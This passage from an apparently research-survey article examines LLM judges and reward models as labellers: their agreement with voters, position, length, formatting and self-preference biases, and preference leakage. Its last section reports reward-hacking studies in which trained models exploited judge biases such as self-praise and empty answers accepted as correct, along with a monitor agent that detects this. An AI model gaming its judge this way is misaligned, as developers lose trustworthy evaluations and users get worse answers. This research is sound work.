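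Agreement with votes measures how well a judge imitates voters, including their mistakes, so the judges may have been right in some cases where they disagreed with users. In 37 of the comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 41% of these cases, and the three judges chose it in 68% to 78%. The judges' own opinions determined which report counted as more correct, so this result may be biased in their favor. Still, a developer who wants sound statistics might reasonably prefer the judge's label to the user's.

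### How often do people agree with one another?

No judge can match every vote, because voters disagree with one another. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to MT-Bench's 80 questions. They also had GPT-4 judge the same answers, and repeated the test with about 3,000 Arena votes.

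| Comparison | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, MT-Bench | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 85% | 66% |
| GPT-4 and the voter, Arena | 87% | 64% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

(The MT-Bench figures are for the first of each question's two turns.)

On this evidence, GPT-4 was as good a judge as another person. Its 87% on Arena is much higher than any judge's result on PPE, probably for two reasons. First, Zheng and colleagues left out every battle that either the voter or GPT-4 called a tie, and they counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when they swapped the order of the answers. That left 1,944 of 3,066 battles, presumably the clearer ones, while PPE leaves out only the voters' ties. Second, the 2023 battles included weak models such as LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from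 about 70% when two models were close in strength to nearly 100% when they were far apart.

The same pattern probably helps Arena Learning, which trains mainly on battles where the judge's scores are far apart. The judge may well agree with people more often on those pairs than on average, but Luo and colleagues didn't measure this.

Disagreement among voters also means that a judge's error rate is lower than it looks. Let p be the chance that one person's verdict matches what most people would say, and q the same chance for the judge. If their errors are independent and every battle is equally hard, the judge agrees with a single voter this often:

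agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For two people, q equals p, so 81% agreement implies that p is about 0.89. If PPE's voters were that consistent, a judge that matched 67% of their votes would side with the majority in 72% of battles. If two voters agreed only 70% of the time, which is plausible for closely matched models, the judge would side with the majority in 77% of battles. On these assumptions, between 23% and 28% of the judge's labels would contradict the majority, compared with the 33% that contradict the individual vote.

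Even a perfect judge would get a mediocre score on data whose labellers often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% among the people who labelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. By the same formula, a judge that always agreed with the majority would match only about 75% of those labels.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested judges on code summaries and commit messages (programmers' descriptions of their changes), points out that pooling several people's ratings into one label can make a judge appear to match or beat humans precisely where the humans disagree. For example, a judge that matches the majority 85% of the time seems better than people who agree with one another 81% of the time, even though each of those people would match the majority about 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing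 GPT-4 with individuals.

When a participant's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the participant GPT-4's explanation. Participants found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of those willing to change had probably missed something, but a fluent explanation can also persuade someone to abandon a correct verdict.

### Current judges and reward models

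Agreement with Arena votes has risen only a little since 2024. The best single judge on PPE was GPT-4o, with 67.7%, and the best reward model was Athene-RM-70B, with 66.6%. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model that Amazon used in its 2026 recipe scores 70.6% on the same kind of votes. If voters are inconsistent, agreement may not be able to rise much further.

Combining several judges improves accuracy only slightly. PPE's best combination was right 68.6% of the time, less than a percentage point above GPT-4o alone. If judges' errors were independent, three judges that were each right 67% of the time would be right 75% of the time by majority vote. The gain is smaller partly because judges make the same mistakes, and partly because no panel can predict a voter's careless click. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on chatbot answers that contain advertising, found that a majority vote of eight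 untrained judges did worse than one small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on human preferences.

Judges are more useful where an answer is objectively right or wrong, but only on some subjects. On PPE's pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the instructions from Arena-Hard, picked the correct one 86% of the time in mathematics and 81% in general knowledge, but only 63% in graduate-level science and 58% in following instructions. It was right 54% of the time on code, where running the program would be a better test.

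The judge's instructions made a large difference. With AlpacaEval's instructions, the same model's accuracy in mathematics dropped from 86% to 63%. Zheng and colleagues had found a similar effect with GPT-4, which accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 mathematics judgments. When they told it to solve the problem before judging, it failed 6 times. When they had it write a solution separately and then gave it that solution as a reference, it failed 3 times.

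A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the test. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the leading models score close to the maximum on RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models. On JudgeBench, where the task is to identify the correct answer to difficult problems in mathematics, code and reasoning, GPT-4o and top reward models reach only about 64%.

A developer can try to identify the doubtful labels instead of raising accuracy. Wang and colleagues built a reward model that produces many possible scores for an answer. The more human annotators disagreed about an answer, the more its scores tended to form separate clusters. The model made better decisions when it could reject uncertain cases, and a developer could use the same signal to drop pairs on which people would probably disagree.

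### Nine reward models label the same answers

Frick and colleagues tested how accurate labels need to be by training models on labels from nine reward models, rather than from prompted judges. The runs differed only in which reward model did the labelling.

The researchers took 7,000 prompts from Arena battles and added 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and MATH, a set of competition math problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of the 8,000 prompts, with varying amounts of randomness. Each of nine reward models then scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and one from a randomly drawn lower rank became the rejected answer. The researchers used the same draw for all nine models.

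This produced nine sets of 8,000 preference pairs. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO and entered the nine models in Arena under code names. For six days in September 2024, they battled only one another and three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 blind votes, which gave each model about 2,000 battles.

| Reward model that chose the pairs | Agreement with votes | Rank correlation | Arena score after training |
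|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (untrained base) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
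| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The scores have margins of error of about 10 points. The top four models are clearly better than the base model, and the bottom four are not measurably different from it. The model trained on the best labels gained 38 points, enough to win 55% of its battles with the base model. It came within 12 points of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times as large. The gain was still 32 points with style control, so longer or more heavily formatted answers explain little of it.

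Labels can therefore be good enough to improve a model even if their source disagrees with voters a third of the time or more. But training with four of the nine reward models on 8,000 prompts produced no visible benefit, though these four agreed with voters only slightly less often on average than the others.

Agreement with individual votes predicted the results best of all the measures the researchers tried. In the table, its correlation with the final Arena score is about 0.71, compared with −0.05 for rank correlation, which had almost no predictive value. Frick and colleagues report 0.77 for their evaluations overall, and 0.80 when they gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst. They suggest that a model in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

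How well a reward model ranks chatbots is a poor guide to how useful its labels are for training. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered the 20 models better than any other reward model in the table, but training on its labels produced no improvement. Frick and colleagues think rank correlation is too coarse a measure. The design of the experiment suggests another reason. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all 16 answers, so the ability to rank GPT-4o above Command R doesn't help in choosing among them.

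### How far the result reaches

With only nine models, the true correlation behind the measured 0.71 could lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9. The researchers also compared many measures across several categories of prompt, and the best of many will look good partly by luck. The table also has clear exceptions. The two InternLM2 reward models agreed with voters almost equally often, but the models trained on their labels finished 31 points apart. OffsetBias had one of the lowest rates of agreement and still produced a gain of 22 points, perhaps because it was better than most at recognising correct answers.

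The votes in PPE, the votes on the trained models and most of the training prompts came from Arena. The experiment therefore shows which labels produce models that Arena's users prefer, but it doesn't show which labels make a model more truthful or more useful elsewhere. None of the nine label sets came from a prompted judge like the one in Arena Learning, so applying the result to such judges is an extrapolation.

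Frick and colleagues warn that their finding may not carry over to other base models or to PPO, which may give the target model more opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) supports that caution. Six of its reward models scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on its benchmark, but the models trained with them using PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tests, and the reward model with the highest benchmark score did not produce the best result. Some other reward models did well on the benchmark but poorly in PPO because they were built from a different model family than the target model or were trained on different kinds of prompts. How well a reward model suits the target model can therefore matter more than a few points of accuracy.

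*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) examined whether reward models that score higher on tests of following one person's preferences also work better in PPO. The rank correlation between test score and PPO performance was 0.03 for a test built from Chatbot Arena data, 0.14 for another existing test and 0.37 for the paper's own. A developer who picks a labeller by benchmark score alone may therefore gain little from the extra accuracy. A small training run judged by new voters is a much better check.

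## Which biases does a model judge put into the data?

With more battles, a judge's random errors average out, but its biases don't, because they consistently favour one kind of answer. To measure a bias, researchers usually change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two answers, and see how the verdicts change.

### Position

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 model judges from nine providers compare MT-Bench's pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the answer shown first half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of that, while GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in GPT-5.4 and several other recent models, so these may behave differently in normal use.

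A judge can score well on this measure and still be unreliable if it favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. The flip rate, the share of pairs where swapping the answers changes the winner, counts both kinds of bias. Across 16 of the judges, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench's harder problems. Small judges flip much more often. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, measured flip rates of 32% to 50% on JudgeBench for four models with at most 8 billion parameters. On the pairs that flipped, the first verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Judging a pair twice in the same order doesn't expose the problem. On a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the comparison changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge.

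The favoured position also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs from SummEval, a collection of text summaries, when the order of the answers was swapped. It chose the second answer both times on 794 of them and the first answer both times on only one. Norman and colleagues found the same model only 4 points away from an even split on MT-Bench. A developer therefore has to measure position bias on the kind of battles the judge will label.

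If a program always shows the target model's answer first, a judge biased toward the first answer will miss some of the target's defeats, and one biased toward the second will record some false defeats. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise. It works better to score each pair in both orders and average the results, which is one way to use Arena Learning's double judging. If the judge adds a point to whichever answer comes first, each answer gets the extra point once, and the average gap between their scores is correct.

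When a judge gives only a verdict and picks a different answer after the order is swapped, developers usually count the pair as a tie, which removes it from the preference data. This can remove most of the data. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared answers in both orders, and their verdicts flipped on 55.4% of pairs. Random mistakes can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that independently picks its preferred answer with probability p each time flips on 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is never more than half. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q flips on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs. The Gemma judge flipped on 78.8%, which fits a q of about 0.88.

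The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. On-policy pairs are often close, so discarding the pairs whose verdict flips when the answers are swapped tends to remove the subtle comparisons and keep the obvious ones. Even among the pairs that did not flip, the judges in Shaik and colleagues' test were right on only 60% to 69%.

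### Length and formatting

Swapping the positions of the two answers does not correct for length bias, because the longer answer is longer in both orders. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested for this bias with 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, but with 50 pairs the standard error can reach 0.14, so neither score differs clearly from zero.

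Norman and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion because the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But longer answers are often better, so even a fair judge should show some positive correlation. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.003, yet on PPE's votes it did little better than guessing when people had chosen the shorter answer. Soumik's test is small, but it keeps the content nearly constant, so it is a better guide to bias.

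Stronger judges seem to be less swayed by padding. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added the same harmless filler text to answers. Their measure of length bias was 0.55 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bold text and lists. On the same kind of scale, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

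Suppose the target model writes its five suggestions for avoiding bugs twice, once in plain paragraphs and once under bold headings. If there are no ties, a bias of +0.76 means that the judge picks the version with headings 88% of the time. A reward model fitted to those labels will score that version about 2.0 higher (log(0.88/0.12)). This is about seven times the 0.28 difference it would learn from the labels of people who chose headings 57% of the time.

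Better instructions can help. Soumik combined swapping the order of the answers with written reasoning and a list of five criteria, which raised agreement with human labels on MT-Bench by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance. This method records a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order, and a tie counted as correct if the human label was also a tie. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing doubtful pairs, which is useful in training but doesn't correct wrong labels.

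### Text that looks familiar

A judge may often pick its own model family's answers because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues measured bias by comparing different judges on the same family's answers. Their judges came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and no judge assessed its own text. They defined bias as the share of support a family gets from its own judge minus the average share it gets from the other three. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The other families' differences ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families would have suggested a bias of 16 points, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

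Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, the judges gave tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in text from other families. When the researchers controlled for this, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. The link may not be causal, because the same quality could make a text both predictable and good.

Hiding the models' names doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own answers if the judge is responding to the writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when the judge didn't know the source, but their judges assessed models' selections,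 not text the models had written, so there was no familiar style to favour. Labelling a selection "self" raised its score and labelling it "other" lowered it, regardless of its actual source.

Judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether answers met requirements that a program could check. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. This ratio compares rare errors, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. One large Qwen model was slightly stricter with its own code. On a test of following instructions, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers, as they do in arena battles, than when they checked requirements one by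 one.

Other studies find weaker or no effects. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a Gemma judge favored its own family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, but a Qwen judge disfavored its own by 2.8. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference for any of three models' answers. Family preference is therefore common but not universal. In a simulated arena, this preference lets an opponent from the judge's family win battles it should lose, and the target model then learns from that opponent's answers.

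### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour an unrelated model that was trained on text from a model related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this bias preference leakage in their paper *Preference Leakage*. They studied three relations between the judge and the model that generates the training data: they are the same model, one inherits from the other (through fine-tuning or training on its output), or both belong to one family.

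In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without assistant training, because that training could already have introduced another model's style. The fine-tuned copies, called students, then competed in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the same three models that had written the answers as judges.

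If i and j are two generators that also act as judges, let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives the student of i against the student of j. The leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average from both judges:

AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

leakage score = ½ × { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) }

On AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the battles with Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student got 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, switching the judge from GPT-4o to Gemini moves GPT-4o's student from 36 rating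 points ahead of Gemini's student to 94 behind.

This table averages the scores from both benchmarks, including later runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Data generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
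| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Judges favour their own students strongly in some pairs and not at all in others. The size of the effect also depends on the judge's prompt, and rewriting it raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%. This score measures how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students, so it doesn't show which judge is wrong. To find out, three people judged the answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Compared with their verdicts, Gemini favoured its student most and Llama least.

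Li and colleagues then varied the relation and the training method, using only the Mistral students and the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini:

| Relation or training method | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Generator and judge are the same model, SFT | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
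| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, DPO | 5.2% |
| Same model, examples in the prompt without training | −2.7% |

In the inheritance runs, a Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the answers for a new Mistral student. The preference was almost as strong after this extra step. A developer may therefore be exposed to it without knowing, because many companies don't disclose whose output their models learned from.

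The low score for DPO suggests that a judge's verdicts pass on much less of its style than its answers do, which matters for simulated arenas. In that run, GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs that other models had written, so the students never copied the judge's text. The experiment covers only one round of DPO, so it doesn't show what happens when the same judge labels the data over several rounds.

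The score rose with the share of related synthetic data, which Li and colleagues varied from 10% to 70% by mixing in text written by people or by other models. They found no safe threshold. Smaller students generally showed more leakage. For Llama 3 students, the score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. The pattern was less regular for Qwen 2.5, where the 3-billion-parameter student scored highest, at 35.4%, and the 14-billion one scored 27.9%. The researchers suggest that small models mainly pick up repeated surface features such as format.

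Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions, which have definite answers, and higher on writing and programming, which the researchers count as more subjective. The reasons judges gave followed the same pattern, with less leakage on completeness than on fairness.

The judges recognised their students' answers at about the rate expected from guessing, so any favouritism did not come from recognising them. But a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers differed detectably depending on the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the format lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%.

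There is less evidence from real leaderboards. AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, ranked three Vicuna models trained on ChatGPT conversations an average of 1.33 places higher than Arena did. With only three models, this difference could easily be chance.

### When opponents, judge and tester are related

Suppose a developer builds a simulated arena from one company's models. A large model competes, a second model from the same series judges, and a third grades the target model after training. The judge may favour the large model by several points more than other judges would, so more of the large model's answers become SFT examples. The target model learns the style of those answers, and the third model then favours it for the same reason the judge favoured the large model.

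The leakage scores give a rough estimate of the last step's effect. If the target model and a rival are equally good and the truth lies midway between the two judges, the 8.9% score for models of the same series raises the win rate from 50% to 54.5%, or 31 rating points. If the tester wrote the training answers, the 23.6% score implies a win rate of 61.8%, or 84 points. Neither figure includes the extra wins that the related opponent gained during data selection.

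Real designs contain parts of this arrangement. GPT-4 wrote some of Nectar's answers, ranked all of them and later graded Starling. In Arena Learning's main experiment, the Llama judge was unrelated to its three opponents, so most of the copied answers had no Llama style. But Arena Learning's larger target model learned from GPT-4o, so testing it with a GPT-4 judge could be affected by leakage within the GPT family.

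Using a different model for the final test is an obvious precaution, but choosing one from another company may not be enough. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had a leakage score close to zero, which can mean either that neither favours its own students or that both prefer the same style. In the second case, a GPT-4 test would not reveal a quirk that a target model had learned from a Llama judge. Even an independent tester only exposes the bias and doesn't remove it from the training data.

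### Panels of judges

A panel of judges from several model families can offset preferences that its members don't share. Pombal and colleagues had one judge from each of five families vote on whether answers followed instructions. The majority verdict showed less self-preference than the individual judges did and was at least as accurate, but some bias remained. The results also depend on which models are on the panel. In Awuni and colleagues' data, including a judge from one competitor's family changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

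Panels do much less about errors that the families have in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth depends on φ, the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

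With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. The panel was less accurate than its best member on a second set of sentences (77.7% against 84.2%) and on RewardBench (92.7% against 95.5%), whose pairs are more like training data. The other eight judges therefore add little to the best one, though a developer needs human labels to know which one is best.

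Using more varied judges didn't solve this. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation. Sampling one judge repeatedly is even less useful. Yang and colleagues raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2% by taking five votes instead of one. Most of Soumik's judges favoured markdown, so a panel of them would favour it too.

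### A sample of human labels

Developers can detect biases that a panel of model judges shares by having people judge a few hundred of the same battles. If the judge and the human labellers disagree on 30% of pairs, detecting a 7-point tilt towards one opponent at two standard errors takes about 240 labelled pairs involving that opponent. Detecting a 3.4-point tilt, the smallest in Awuni and colleagues' study, takes about 1,000.

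The developer can also use human labels to correct the judge. Li and colleagues tried several remedies on human-labelled battles between GPT-4's students and other models. Warning the judge against bias didn't help. Estimating the bias from similar labelled examples and subtracting it reduced their error measure from 17.8 to 7.3, where zero means that the judge errs equally in both directions. *CHARM* applied a similar idea to reward models, using Arena scores as the human reference.

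Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that such corrections can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. The proof is about evaluating models, not training them, but it suggests that developers of the strongest models can't replace most human judgments by correcting a model judge with a small sample of human labels. The human labellers also need enough time to check facts.

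### Many developers, few judges

If many developers use the same few judges, biases that would otherwise differ from model to model can spread across the field. Suppose ten companies train with one judge that gives lower scores to answers containing an unusual but useful suggestion for avoiding bugs. All ten models learn to leave the suggestion out. A later arena battle between two of them won't reveal the loss, because neither answer contains the suggestion.

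Choosing different judges would help only partly. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the wrong label to 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Nine developers who each used a different judge's labels would all have those 51 mistakes in their training data. The judges were classifying sentences, so the share of items they all get wrong could be quite different for open-ended answers.

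There is also evidence that models' answers are becoming alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that answers converge across 105 language models. It also cites a study of 26,000 open-ended requests in which judges and reward models preferred the most common answers. The review *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reports that post-training makes answers less varied and attributes this to the make-up of the training data. If judges favour common answers, training on their verdicts should make rare answers even less common.

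That last step is an inference, since models could also converge because they were trained on the same web pages or on outputs from the same stronger models. Preference training also doesn't always reduce variety. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found that the number of meaningfully different answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not collapse after DPO or GRPO, and sometimes rose. Answers became more varied even on questions with one right answer, where variety is unwelcome. To isolate the judges' effect, researchers would have to train several models with one shared judge, train the same models separately with a different judge for each, and compare how similar the answers became within each group.

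## What happens when a model is trained to win over a judge?

A model that trains to win a judge's approval can learn the judge's biases along with what makes an answer good. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the amount a judge adds to an answer's score for features that don't improve the answer, such as headings or a confident tone. Noise is random error in the score. In this framework, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while true quality stays level or falls.

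Suppose the target model writes four answers to the request for five suggestions for writing software with fewer bugs, and the judge likes bold headings. The numbers are invented:

| Answer | True quality | Bias | Noise | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific tips in plain text | 7.0 | 0 | +0.2 | 7.2 |
| Good tips under headings | 6.5 | +1.0 | −0.1 | 7.4 |
| Fair tips with some bold words | 6.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 6.8 |
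| Vague tips under headings | 5.5 | +1.0 | +0.1 | 6.6 |

The second answer wins, although the first is better. The winner's quality is 0.25 points above the average of the four answers, and its bias is 0.375 points above average. Training on this result therefore teaches the model more about using headings than about giving good tips.

The same thing happens on average over many prompts. If quality, bias and noise vary independently and follow bell curves, each contributes to the winner's average lead in proportion to its variance. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and bias and noise half a point each, the best-scored of 16 answers beats the average answer by about 2.2 points, with 1.4 points from quality and 0.36 each from bias and noise. If the answers become more similar in quality, so that its standard deviation also falls to half a point, bias makes up a third of the lead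 instead of a sixth.

As with labels, noise in rewards does less lasting harm than bias. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) found this contrast in a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

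True quality still rises in my bell-curve example. It falls when the model has little quality left to gain, or when the feature the judge favours lowers quality, as when padding crowds out advice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern for reward models in 2022 and called it overoptimization. They trained models against one reward model and scored the results with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for people. The training score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

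### Planting a bias in the judge

Outside an experiment, nobody can measure an answer's true quality directly, so hacking is hard to tell from improvement. Wang and colleagues got around this by adding a bias themselves. One judge scored answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and a second added 0.5 points whenever it found a feature the researchers had chosen. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The researchers used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score and tracked the two parts separately.

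They tried four features on two tasks. The table gives the training step at which hacking began:

| Planted bias | Following instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A set layout | 301 | No hacking |

The model learned to exploit a bias in the judge sooner when the feature the judge favored already appeared in good answers. In the first 60 steps, the planted words were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, so ordinary learning did not discourage them. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model took at least four times as long to exploit it.

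The self-praise bonus did the most damage. On a test of following instructions, the model trained with it scored 23.7%, compared with 33.3% after training without a planted bias and 31.7% before any training. On medical questions, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8. Yet the self-praising instruction model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard and the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have picked the model that was worse at following instructions.

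Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking, without access to the planted bias. It identified when the hacking began in all six hacked runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six. Every run in this comparison had been hacked, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

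A judge may have many flaws, and a model won't necessarily exploit the worst one first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted the order from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the trick × chance that the judge accepts it

The tricks were empty answers, such as a lone bracket, that some judges accept as correct solutions to mathematics problems. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards per step. Hacking occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have correctly predicted the first trick in only six of those runs.

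All 12 cases involved hard prompts. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so a false success gets the most weight when real successes are rare. If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each accepted answer gets about 0.5. A developer who uses reinforcement learning only on prompts that the target model handles badly may therefore increase the risk.

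These results also depend on deliberately planted tricks. Lyu and colleagues mixed the tricks into the model's fine-tuning data because the untouched model almost never produced them. When they left the tricks out, they saw no hacking within 300 training steps.

### Hacking that nobody planted

Other experiments used unmodified judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts but was not used in training.

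Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited to the model. With the weak judge, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

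Even in the strong-judge run, the panel's verdict on the medical answers depended on whether it used the rubric. It preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts with the rubric, but the untrained model on 78% without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less concise, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so a longer answer could gain points even as it got worse. Each setting had only one training run, but the pattern appeared in all four settings.

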